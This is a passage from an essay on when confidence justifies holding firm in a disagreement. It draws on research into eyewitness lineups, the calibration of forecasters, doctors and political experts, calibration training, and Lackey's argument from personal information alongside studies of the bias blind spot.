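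The best evidence that these conditions matter is for the second, that the suspect should not stand out. Stacy Wetmore and colleagues compared fair lineups with lineups in which an innocent suspect stood out. Among witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating, 100% of those who picked the suspect from a fair lineup were right, compared with 80% of those who picked the suspect from an unfair one. In an experiment by Melissa Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were right about 86% of the time when the feature was visible on everyone in the lineup or on nobody, but only about 66% of the time when the suspect alone had it. The 86% is well below the usual figure for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

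A suspect can stand out in a lineup even when the police haven't been careless. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he looked like a sketch the victim had helped make. The real attacker looked strikingly like him, and McAlister spent 29 years in prison. When the police find a suspect through a sketch or security camera image, Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the image.

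### How witnesses become surer without becoming more accurate

A casual remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" can make a mistaken witness much more confident. A review of such experiments by Nancy Steblay and colleagues found an average increase of about one standard deviation. If confidence ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a witness from the middle of the group to above about 84% of it. The remark has less effect on witnesses who chose correctly, so it narrows the gap in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses.

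Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe (2001) showed that officers can raise a witness's confidence without saying anything to confirm the choice. They assigned volunteers to act as witnesses or to run the lineups, and led some of those running them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, though he was never in the lineup. They told everyone running a lineup to follow a script. Yet witnesses who happened to choose the expected person were much more confident than those whose lineup was run by someone with no expectation. Videotapes showed differences in how the people running the lineups behaved after the choice. All of them believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

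Feedback also changes how confident witnesses remember being. In most of these experiments, researchers ask, "How confident were you at the time of the identification?", and witnesses who have heard an encouraging remark report more confidence than those who haven't. Thompson wrote in 2000 that she had been completely confident when she picked Cotton's photograph. In a study by Wells and Amy Bradfield, most witnesses said that the feedback hadn't affected their answer, but it had affected these witnesses as much as the others.

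A second lineup can also raise confidence by making an innocent suspect look familiar. The witness may have first seen him in the earlier lineup, but the Association for Psychological Science explains that she may attribute the familiarity to the crime. This can happen even if the police run both lineups perfectly. Thompson, for example, saw Cotton in a live lineup after picking his photograph.

Wells and two colleagues found in 1981 that witnesses also became more confident when they expected cross-examination and were encouraged to prepare for it. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid and easier to recall, and that people take this ease as a sign that the memory is true.

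Sometimes a witness has a good reason to become more confident. If she learns that the suspect's fingerprints were at the scene, she should think he is more likely to be guilty, but her memory of his face is no better than before. If she then tells the jury that she is certain, and the jurors also hear about the fingerprints, they will count the same evidence twice.

### What happened in the exoneration cases

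Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of his 190 misidentification cases. According to Berkowitz and colleagues, witnesses in 64 of these cases had at some point picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15 they had said they never saw the culprit's face. These groups overlap and together include 91 cases, or 57%. BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable* reports that 125 of the 161 records contained evidence of suggestive or encouraging remarks by police.

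Wixted once told a jury that in all 91 cases the witness had made clear that they were not confident. Berkowitz and colleagues object that only 34 of those cases include testimony about early doubts. If a witness first picked a different person, that is a good reason to distrust a later identification, but it doesn't show how sure the witness felt. The records of the other 70 cases don't show that those witnesses were confident from the start, either. Only four of the 161 cases had a full recording of the identification, and lawyers did not always ask about it at trial. Feedback makes people remember being more confident than they were, so 34 may well be an undercount.

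Wixted's team has since examined a larger set of more than 900 exonerations involving misidentification in court, according to the BBC Science Focus article *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*. The team, which published its analysis in 2025, found reports of the first identification in 208 of these cases. The witness had confidently picked the innocent suspect in 18 of those. In the other 190, the witness had picked a filler, said that the culprit wasn't there, or chosen the suspect hesitantly.

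So in about 91% of the cases with a report, the first test had given the police a reason for doubt. This is strong evidence that courts convicted innocent people by ignoring what witnesses first said. These cases can't be used to estimate how often confident witnesses are wrong, because exoneration records leave out the confident witnesses who were right. The 208 cases may also be unrepresentative, because innocent people whose accusers were sure from the beginning may find it harder to clear their names. Wixted counts five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped overturn the conviction.

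### Objections from real lineups and poor views

Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments showed how easily misleading information alters memories, and Rachel Greenspan replied to Wixted and Wells's *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* in the same journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's (2017) summary of the exchange, they found that police used some of the five conditions more consistently than others. They asked what a court should make of a lineup that meets, say, three of the five. Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund answered that confidence can still be informative when some conditions are missing. But nobody can yet quantify the effect of each missing condition. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that, apart from unfair lineups, researchers have not studied in detail how breaking each condition affects the accuracy of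 confident witnesses.

A perfect lineup can also come too late to test a witness's original memory. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk is convinced that this is the same man and takes the newspaper to the police, who put the man in a lineup. The clerk picks him confidently, but the photograph may already have changed the clerk's memory. Such encounters may be common. Of 703 people cleared after mistaken identifications, 321 had first come under suspicion because of an eyewitness's memory, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street.

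Another objection is that people may not realise how poor their view was. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 842 children and 213 adults a staged crime through virtual reality headsets. The culprit was visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was poor in every age group, even after the longer view, and high confidence did not predict accuracy. Moore and colleagues conclude that proper lineup procedures are not enough to make confident witnesses highly accurate.

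Their results are a serious warning about children but weaker evidence about adults, because too few adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot that group's accuracy. Most adults with weak memories seem to have known that they shouldn't be sure. That fits *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups in the lab* (2025), which compares laboratory and police data and concludes that poor viewing conditions make confident identifications much rarer, but that the few that remain are still highly accurate. The paper leaves open whether this holds in extremely bad conditions.

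Moore and colleagues list several other studies in which the accuracy of confident witnesses fell below 95%, for instance when they had seen the culprit from far away. Confidence would still be informative at 90% accuracy, but one wrong identification in ten is a lot if a conviction depends on it. Berkowitz and colleagues cite a study in which people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

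Despite these disputes, the two camps partly agree. In a survey that BBC Science Focus describes, 90% of memory experts accepted that confidence can be informative if police use good procedures and record it immediately. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that low confidence at the first lineup is a warning sign, but they reject the claim that high confidence at that stage outweighs everything else in a case.

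### When a witness may hold firm

In a disagreement, when a witness was confident matters more than how confident she was. Suppose she picked the suspect from a fair lineup and was immediately very sure, which gives her a credence of about 0.97 that he is guilty. A second witness, who saw the crime separately and is right 80% of the time, says he is not the man. By the same calculation as for the claim held at 0.9, her credence should fall to about 0.89, which is still high enough for her to keep her belief.

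Now suppose that she hesitated at the lineup, so that her starting credence should be about 0.64. After the same disagreement, it should fall to about 0.31, and she should think the suspect is probably innocent. If encouragement from the police has made her certain by the time of the trial, she may start from 0.97 and wrongly stand her ground. (These figures assume that half of all lineups contain the culprit and that the two witnesses make mistakes independently. An innocent suspect who closely resembles the culprit could fool both of them.)

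This supports a limited form of steadfastness. A witness's early confidence can be a good reason for her to keep her belief when someone disagrees. It also meets Christensen's independence requirement, because a written record of how sure she was, together with studies of similar witnesses, lets her judge her reliability without relying on the disputed memory. But she can't rely on how sure she feels now, or even how sure she remembers feeling, because both may have changed without her noticing.

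A hesitant first identification is a reason for doubt however the police ran the lineup, but a confident one is a reason to hold firm only if they ran it well. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* finds that people's confidence before a lineup that they will recognise the culprit does not predict whether they do. Someone who reads that eyewitnesses are overconfident, as the murder witness in Sherrilyn Roush's example does, therefore needs to know when and how the witnesses in the research reported their confidence.

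### Recording confidence at once

The legal remedy is to have an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect ask the witness how sure she is as soon as she picks someone, and write down or film her answer. Wixted and Wells think juries should use only this statement to judge the identification. Asking her at trial how sure she was doesn't work, because feedback may have changed her memory of it. Without the record, jurors see only how confident she is in court, and they tend to trust confident witnesses.

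Recording a witness's initial confidence preserves her first answer but doesn't stop her from becoming surer afterwards. Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett therefore also propose that the police test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes this reform as simple and free. Two of its proposers, Loftus and Garrett, also helped to write the criticism of overselling confidence.

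The US National Academy of Sciences recommended in 2014 that police record witnesses' confidence. BuzzFeed News reported that over two-thirds of the more than 1,000 American police departments in a 2013 survey appeared to be doing so already. But practice varies widely, and BBC Science Focus reports that the UK, where identification procedures are centrally controlled, has no recommendation to record confidence.

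Even a promptly recorded statement of confidence needs interpreting, because one witness may say "80%" when she is as sure as she ever gets and another may say it when she has serious doubts. Travis Seale-Carlisle, a psychologist at the University of Aberdeen, has trained an algorithm on what people in a simulated study said while making identifications. In a kind of recalibration, it estimates from a witness's words how likely she is to be right. His team plans to try it on real cases.

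## Doctors, weather forecasters and political experts

Few eyewitnesses make a second identification, but doctors and weather forecasters answer similar questions thousands of times. Practice has largely brought weather forecasters' confidence into line with their accuracy, while many doctors and political experts remain overconfident after years of work. Much of the difference seems to come from how quickly and clearly each group learns whether it was right.

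### Rain in St. Louis

The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean well calibrated.

An earlier experiment at the St. Louis forecast office suggests how narrow this skill can be. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from fourteen forecasters over one winter. Each set included the chance of rain or snow at an average spot in the metropolitan area, which is what the public forecast officially means, and the chance of rain or snow somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of twenty gauges.

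The chance of rain somewhere in an area is never lower than the chance at any single gauge, and it is often much higher. Suppose each of two suburbs has a 20% chance of rain. If rain always falls on both or neither, the chance of rain somewhere is also 20%. If showers hit each suburb independently, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

The forecasters' probabilities for an average spot were quite reliable, but rain or snow fell somewhere in the area considerably more often than they predicted. One plausible reason is that the weather service usually measured rain at a single official gauge in each area, so the forecasters had years of feedback on forecasts for one spot and little on whether rain fell anywhere in the area. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Some forecasters may also have confused the two questions, although their response sheets defined both. Five of the fourteen forecasters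 made 83% of the forecasts, so the results mostly reflect those five.

### Doctors and difficult cases

Doctors rarely have to state a probability and then check it against the outcome. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (reprinted 2009), studied doctors at an outpatient clinic treating patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they recognised which symptoms were better evidence for it and seemed to allow correctly for how common it was. Caution may have played a part in the overestimates, since missing a case of pneumonia can be dangerous, but a cautious doctor can order an X-ray when the probability is low without overestimating it.

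In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover a mistake. However, the study used only two difficult cases, so the 5.8% may reflect those particular cases more than doctors' general accuracy on difficult ones.

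In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by writing 60 cases based on official guidelines. Each described a patient with an acute headache, and 52 French doctors decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the cases were urgent because they contained at least one "red flag", such as a fever or a stiff neck. After each decision, the doctors marked their confidence on a scale from a random guess to complete certainty, which the researchers scored from 50% to 100%.

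The doctors were right 78.6% of the time, and their confidence averaged 87.5%. This gap of about nine points is much smaller than Meyer's results would suggest, but 46 of the 52 doctors were overconfident. Their confidence also varied little with difficulty. In a typical case with a single red flag, 58% of them chose correctly, compared with about 87% when there were no red flags or several, yet their confidence was about the same in all three kinds of case.

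Their confidence did contain some information, since the typical doctor was four percentage points more confident when right than when wrong. A colleague might not notice such a small difference, and Lakhlifi and colleagues question whether it would affect what doctors do in practice.

In other recent studies, confidence matched accuracy to varying degrees. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, about 70% of participants answered the easiest case correctly and 35% the hardest, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. A European study of suspicious marks on the face, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, found that doctors' accuracy roughly followed their ratings of each case's difficulty but didn't seem to follow their confidence. If other studies confirm this, asking a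 doctor how hard a case looks may be more useful than asking how sure she is. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a better match between confidence and accuracy for ear infections. Participants were more confident about the condition they diagnosed more accurately, and the most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident.

Experience doesn't reliably have this effect. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared doctors' confidence with their accuracy. Confidence and accuracy often didn't match, however experienced the doctors were, although in some studies experienced doctors were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence. Aiyer and colleagues suggest accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and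 the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of practice and the quantity of information. This would explain how a doctor can become more accurate during her career but remain just as overconfident.

Doctors can be well calibrated on some questions. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four groups of doctors estimated real patients' chances of survival, and all four were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced doctors did best overall, mainly because their estimates had better resolution. Survival is an unambiguous outcome, and intensive care staff often learn it soon.

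### Political experts

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, to estimate the probabilities of future political and economic events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019) gives the number of predictions as roughly 28,000, while the bookseller Herder gives it as about 82,000. The counts may differ because an expert who gives probabilities for three possible outcomes can be counted as making one prediction or three.

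In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. The overconfident person in the example of the claim held at 0.9, who should have switched to her adviser's answer, had the same figures.

The political experts' knowledge did not make them much better at forecasting. It raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, and their forecasts were worse than those of simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue.

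Tetlock called the experts who forecast better foxes, because they drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, and the worse ones hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything. Qualifications, politics and access to secret information did not explain the difference in performance. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible".

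Hedgehogs had less reason than foxes to hold firm, but they changed their views less when events surprised them. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each expert should have moved, given the probabilities the expert had stated beforehand. According to Collins, *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert should have gone from 90% to 60%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 72% and a typical hedgehog at about 84%.

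### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had interviewed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. He went on feeling sure even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

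1. **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses. Public information gives almost no warning of a rise in a share price, because traders will already have acted on it.
2. **A chance to learn those regularities.** The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

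Rain forecasts meet both conditions. Many professionals meet them in some parts of their job but not in others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get good feedback on their short-term judgements, but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Kahneman thinks they gain confidence from the short-term judgements and carry it over to the long-term ones.

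Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Experts who lack skill may not notice, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is, so several weak clues that point the same way can make someone very sure. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment in which Oskamp gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

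Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting impossible, and cite Tetlock's experts, who failed to beat untrained newspaper readers. That may be slightly too strong, since the foxes did a little better than chance. Unpredictability also doesn't explain the experts' overconfidence, because someone can be well calibrated about events that nobody can predict, like the forecaster who always says 50%. Tetlock's experts could have given probabilities close to the long-run frequency of coups or recessions, but they said 90%. To learn that this was too high, they would have needed a record of their forecasts and the outcomes.

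### Training with scored feedback

Calibration training quickly gives people a record of how often they are right at each level of confidence. They answer questions, state their confidence in each answer, and then see the results. Participants improved in two experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), and a course of three sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer one. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training.

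The limited carry-over makes sense if people learn a simple correction, such as saying 75% when they feel 90% sure. This works as long as the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. On easier questions, where people tend to be underconfident, the same correction would make them more underconfident.

Feedback has helped doctors too, but mainly on easy cases. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compared interns who got no feedback, feedback on their performance, or feedback with more information. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6%, 11% and 22% of the variation in accuracy in the three groups. On difficult cases, it accounted for no more than 2% in any group. These percentages come from an exploratory analysis. They measure how closely confidence followed accuracy, so they don't show whether the interns were overconfident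 on average.

A possible reason for the difference, according to the dermatology study *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, is that doctors may need the same knowledge to judge their confidence in a diagnosis as to make it, in which case feedback can't do much for someone who doesn't know the disease. The study also cites a review by Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. Aiyer and colleagues report that educational courses and simply telling doctors to reflect were similarly ineffective. Explicitly asking doctors to consider other diagnoses did improve their accuracy and calibration.

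Kadane and Lichtenstein doubted that calibration training was worthwhile at all. The results are more encouraging for people who will keep answering the same kind of question, but they give little reason to think that a general course will make someone calibrated on everything.

### What an expert needs before holding firm

Suppose two of the French doctors disagree about whether a headache is urgent. Each is right 78.6% of the time, so their answers are equally likely to be correct. But if one trusts her own 87.5% confidence and treats her colleague as 78.6% reliable, she will conclude that she is 66% likely to be right. Her colleague can reason the same way about himself.

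Doctors who disagree can't settle the matter by asking which of them is usually more confident, because the study found no correlation between a doctor's average confidence and accuracy. Seniority didn't help either, although the study included 52 doctors and could have missed a modest effect.

An overconfident expert can still have good reason to hold firm against someone who knows less. When one of these doctors disagrees with a patient who would be right 55% of the time, the doctor will be right about 75% of the time, assuming the two make mistakes independently. Her 78.6% record entitles her to keep her answer, and would do so even if she felt unsure.

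That record has to come from the same kind of question. The St. Louis forecasters had good reason to defend a 30% chance of rain at an average spot, but much less reason to defend the same number for rain somewhere in the city. Experts must define the kind of question narrowly enough to exclude tasks that only sound similar, but broadly enough to include a few hundred past answers. Many long-term forecasts have no such record, because an expert who predicts events ten years ahead will retire before she has collected enough results. If an equally informed colleague disagrees with her, neither her title nor her feeling of certainty is a good reason to keep her forecast at 90%.

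## Knowing oneself better than one's opponent

Even an expert with no useful track record knows things about herself that she doesn't know about a colleague, such as whether she slept last night, whether she read the whole file and whether she means what she is saying. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks such knowledge can justify keeping her view when they disagree. Psychologists have found that people judge themselves less accurately than they think, but these findings weaken some parts of Lackey's argument much more than others.

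### Lackey's argument

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that the force of a peer's disagreement depends on how much confidence a person's evidence justified beforehand, and on what she knows about her own situation. This includes personal information, which is what she knows about how her own mind is working but doesn't know about her opponent's. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, quotes some of Lackey's examples: a person may know that she isn't depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, but not know the same about her opponent.

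With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is highly confident of a claim, and her evidence justifies that confidence.
2. She has more information about her own state than about her opponent's.
3. That information is accurate.
4. It is also favourable, because it shows that she is sincere, sober and paying attention.
5. So if someone she took for a peer denies the claim, the likelier explanation is that something is wrong with the other person, and she may keep her belief.

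Personal information acts as a symmetry breaker, a reason to think that one of two apparent peers is more likely to be mistaken. In one of Lackey's cases, someone has lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eats at a Thai restaurant on Michigan Avenue. A neighbour who has lived in the city just as long, and sometimes eats at the same restaurant, says that it is on State Street. Most people in the first resident's position would stay confident that it is on Michigan Avenue, and Lackey's view explains why they are entitled to.

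Besong thinks the first premise is best read as a claim about justification, not about how sure someone feels. The view therefore doesn't justify steadfastness in a person who is more confident than her evidence supports, although she may not notice that she is overconfident.

### Why $450 is easier to dismiss than $45

On Lackey's view, a diner may hold firm against a friend who says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, but not against one who says $45, because very high confidence is justified only in the first case. Besong points out that Lackey doesn't explain why confidence should have this role, but a small calculation suggests a reason.

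Some mistakes are ordinary slips, such as forgetting to carry a one. They leave no trace, so personal information can't rule them out. Others happen because something is badly wrong, such as when the person is drunk or joking. People usually know whether this is true of themselves. Suppose a diner can put the chance that something is badly wrong with her at 0.1%, but has to allow 1% for her friend. If each also has a 5% chance of slipping in mental arithmetic, the friend's total chance of error is about 6% and the diner's is about 5.1%. When exactly one of them is wrong, the chance that it is the friend is only 54%.

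Hardly anyone slips when judging whether one share can exceed the whole bill. If she and her friend each have a 0.01% chance of slipping, the friend's total chance of error is 1.01% and hers is 0.11%. The friend is then about 90% likely to be the one who is wrong. She knows no more about herself than before, but that knowledge now covers nearly all the ways she could have gone wrong.

Diego Machuca objects in *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (2021) that the friend can reason in the same way. The objection isn't decisive while the two know little about each other, because a friend who is drunk or joking can't honestly use the argument. But if the friend convinces her that he is sober and serious, she should lower his 1% to 0.1%, which makes them equally likely to be wrong. Her advantage came from knowing less about him than about herself, so a few questions can remove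 it.

This result seems odd in the $450 case. If her friend earnestly insisted that one share was more than the total, she would probably doubt his assurances before she doubted that a part is smaller than the whole. But she would then be using the disputed claim to judge him, which Christensen's independence requirement forbids, and her justification for holding firm would no longer come from personal information.

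In *Disagreement* (2024), Machuca also objects that people in real disputes usually can't tell how good an opponent's evidence is, how reliable he is in general or how well his mind is working at the time. This ignorance can count in the opponent's favour as well as against him. A diner who doesn't know whether the stranger at her table is drunk also doesn't know whether he is an accountant and better at sums than she is. Lackey's argument is safer between old friends, who have already established that they are about equally good at sums, but old friends are also better at noticing when the other is drunk.

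### A thief in the library

Besong mainly objects that Lackey's view permits dogmatism. On the most natural reading of that view, a highly justified belief is immune to a peer's disagreement whenever the believer knows more about her own mental state than about the peer's. People nearly always do, so nearly all highly justified beliefs would be immune.

Besong adapts a well-known example to show what is wrong with this reading. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognises him as a student, Tom Grabit. Keith calls out Tom's name, and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence, who also knows Tom well, says the man wasn't Tom. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin called John. Keith should clearly become less confident. But on this reading he may stay as confident as he was, because his belief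 was highly justified and he knows more about his own state than about Terence's.

A defender of Lackey could answer that Keith should change his mind because of the news about the twin, not because a peer disagrees. Besong considers a rule amended along these lines, which protects a belief unless the facts an opponent reports would undermine it if they were true. This rule gives the right result for Keith but not in every case. Suppose two people split a lunch bill, and one gets $12 and the other $15. Both check on calculators and get the same answers. Lackey and many other philosophers think that each may hold firm. But the person who got $15 reports having done the sum correctly on a calculator, and if that were true, $12 would be wrong. The amended rule would therefore require the person who got $12 to give way.

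The underlying difficulty is that people weigh what an opponent tells them by how much they trust the opponent. If Keith can use personal information to conclude that something is wrong with Terence, he can also use it to disbelieve Terence's story about the twin.

The philosopher Michael Bergmann holds the milder view that justified confidence and personal information are enough only when the most rational response is to think the other person mistaken. Besong finds this more promising but complains that nobody has said when that condition holds. The calculation about the bill suggests part of an answer. Keith could be sober, sincere and fully attentive and still mistake one twin for the other. Once he hears about John, he has to allow for a kind of error that his personal information doesn't cover, just as a diner must allow for slips in mental arithmetic.

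### What people miss when they look inward

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) reviews evidence that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In a 2002 study, Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. They rated how far each applied to them and to the average American, and thought themselves less susceptible to all eight. Students comparing themselves with others in their seminar showed the same tendency, as did travellers at San Francisco airport comparing themselves with other travellers.

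Another experiment created disagreements between pairs of participants. Both members of each pair took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The researchers then told one that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their real performance. Those with good scores tended to call the test valid, and those with bad scores tended to call it invalid. After reading about the self-serving bias, participants were more inclined to think that it had distorted their partner's opinion of the test than their own.

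The more people disagree with someone, the less they credit that person with good reasons. In another study, Stanford students gave their views on ten issues, including abortion and capital punishment, and then judged a fellow student's anonymous answers. Their level of disagreement had a correlation of −0.58 with how far they credited the other student with good reasons, but only 0.18 with how far they suspected bias. So people tend to conclude that an opponent has reasoned badly even when they have no personal information to support it.

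Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute the blind spot partly to an "introspection illusion". People search their own minds for signs of bias, but most biases operate outside awareness, so they find nothing and conclude that they are unbiased. In one experiment, some participants rated themselves against their peers on several traits, while others only imagined doing so. Those who made the ratings were less willing to admit that a wish to look good might have influenced them, even when they had rated themselves above their peers.

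These findings bear on different premises of Lackey's argument. The introspection illusion casts doubt on the second, that a person has more information about herself. She has more thoughts and feelings to examine, but they may contain no information about her biases. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found that outsiders can even judge a person more accurately than she judges herself. They asked students to predict how they and others would behave when self-interest might influence them, for example when deciding whether to support a charity drive. The students were generally right about other people and too generous about themselves. The blind spot casts doubt on the third premise, because someone who finds no bias in herself may be wrong. The fourth premise is doubtful if people generally rate themselves too highly, since the information may then look favourable to her only because she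 is the one assessing it.

However, none of these studies asked people whether they were drunk, and people seem able to acknowledge a weakness when they can see it. The blind spot was small or absent for biases that people can notice in themselves, such as underestimating how long a task will take. Participants also freely admitted that they procrastinated and were afraid of public speaking. A diner can count the glasses of wine she has had, which leaves her less room to flatter herself than when she judges whether she is fair-minded. Lackey's argument is therefore safest when it rests on plain facts, such as how much someone has had to drink.

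Someone whose judgement is impaired can miss plain facts, even about their own condition, that onlookers can see. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes experiments from the early twentieth century in which the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators sat in a steel chamber while a pump thinned the air. Two scientists planned to stay for an hour at very low pressure. People watching from outside saw that the pair had turned blue, were shaking and could hardly stand, so they opened a tap to let air in. The notes from inside the chamber include the indignant comment "some bastard has turned tap".

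The result depends heavily on how accurate the personal information is. If the chance that something is badly wrong with the diner is really 0.5% rather than 0.1%, the chance that the friend who said $450 is the one who is wrong falls from 90% to 67%.

### Three excuses for not adjusting

A person who learns all this may still think it applies only to other people. Elga (2003) begins *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* with a friend, Daria, who believes in astrology. She accepts that scientific studies are strong evidence against it and has no comparable evidence for it, but keeps believing because it makes her happy. Elga thinks she breaks the basic rule that one ought not to have beliefs that go against what one reasonably thinks one's evidence supports.

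Elga then read the research showing that people overrate their friendliness, driving, leadership and much else. It convinced him, but he went on rating himself as highly as before. He notes that if he had learned that people overestimate how long they spend in lifts, he would have corrected his own estimates at once. He seemed to be doing what he criticised in Daria, so he looked for a reason the research might not apply to him.

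One excuse is that the evidence is merely statistical and doesn't show anything about a particular person on a particular occasion. Elga compares this with the case of a pilot who learns mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. She should lower her estimate of her altitude even though nobody has tested her altimeter.

People might also rate themselves highly because they choose standards that suit them. A cautious driver judges driving by safety and a fast driver judges it by decisiveness, so both can call themselves excellent without being mistaken. Elga agrees that this explains some of the results. But people also overrate themselves when the standard is fixed, for example when they predict how quickly they will recover from an illness.

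The last excuse is that the participants in these studies were a different sort of people, often undergraduates. Elga replies that managers overrate themselves too, and that in one survey 94% of college professors said their work was above average. He knows of no study of philosophers but suspects they are especially vulnerable, because one of the most persistent illusions is people's belief that they formed their own views by weighing the evidence objectively.

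Elga concludes that he lowers his opinion of himself when he reflects on the research, but forgets to when he goes back to cooking or lecturing. He thinks this is better than Daria's position, because he corrects himself whenever he notices the problem. If so, a disagreement could be useful simply as a reminder to reflect.

But many people may not be in the reflective state Elga describes. He cites experiments in which participants learned about people's tendency to overrate themselves. A reminder of this tendency would not have helped them, because they accepted that other people had it but insisted that their own ratings had been realistic or even too modest.

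### Better than average without vanity

High self-ratings can have causes other than self-flattery. Like Lackey, Moore and Small assume in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* that people know more about themselves than about others. Most people tell the truth most of the time, but each can be sure of this only about herself, so most people think they are more honest than others. They may be underestimating other people while judging themselves accurately.

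If this explanation is right, the effect should also appear when people compare two strangers. Moore and Small told 113 volunteers about two people who had competed in a trivia quiz, and showed them the answers one of them had given. When the quiz was easy, the volunteers estimated a score of about 9.5 out of ten for the person whose answers they had seen, whichever of the two it was, and 8.8 or 8.3 for the other. They had no reason to flatter a stranger, but they could see that this one had done well and had to guess about the other.

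Another experiment used easy and hard versions of a weight-guessing task like Prims and Moore's. People who learned only their own scores put themselves ahead of others on the easy version (8.0 to 6.9) and behind on the hard one (2.9 to 3.7). Those who learned only the average score of others should have shown the opposite pattern. They did put themselves ahead on the hard version (3.3 to 2.9), but they also put themselves ahead on the easy one (8.4 to 7.9). Moore and Small think the easy-version result was probably self-enhancement, which people have the most room for when they know how others did but not how they did themselves.

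This partly rescues Lackey's fourth premise. A diner may think that she is likelier to be sober than her friend only because she has checked her own sobriety and not her friend's. Unequal information can't explain the whole blind spot, though, because people who fail to notice their own biases are mistaken about themselves, not just cautious in guessing about others.

### Are one's peers really one's betters?

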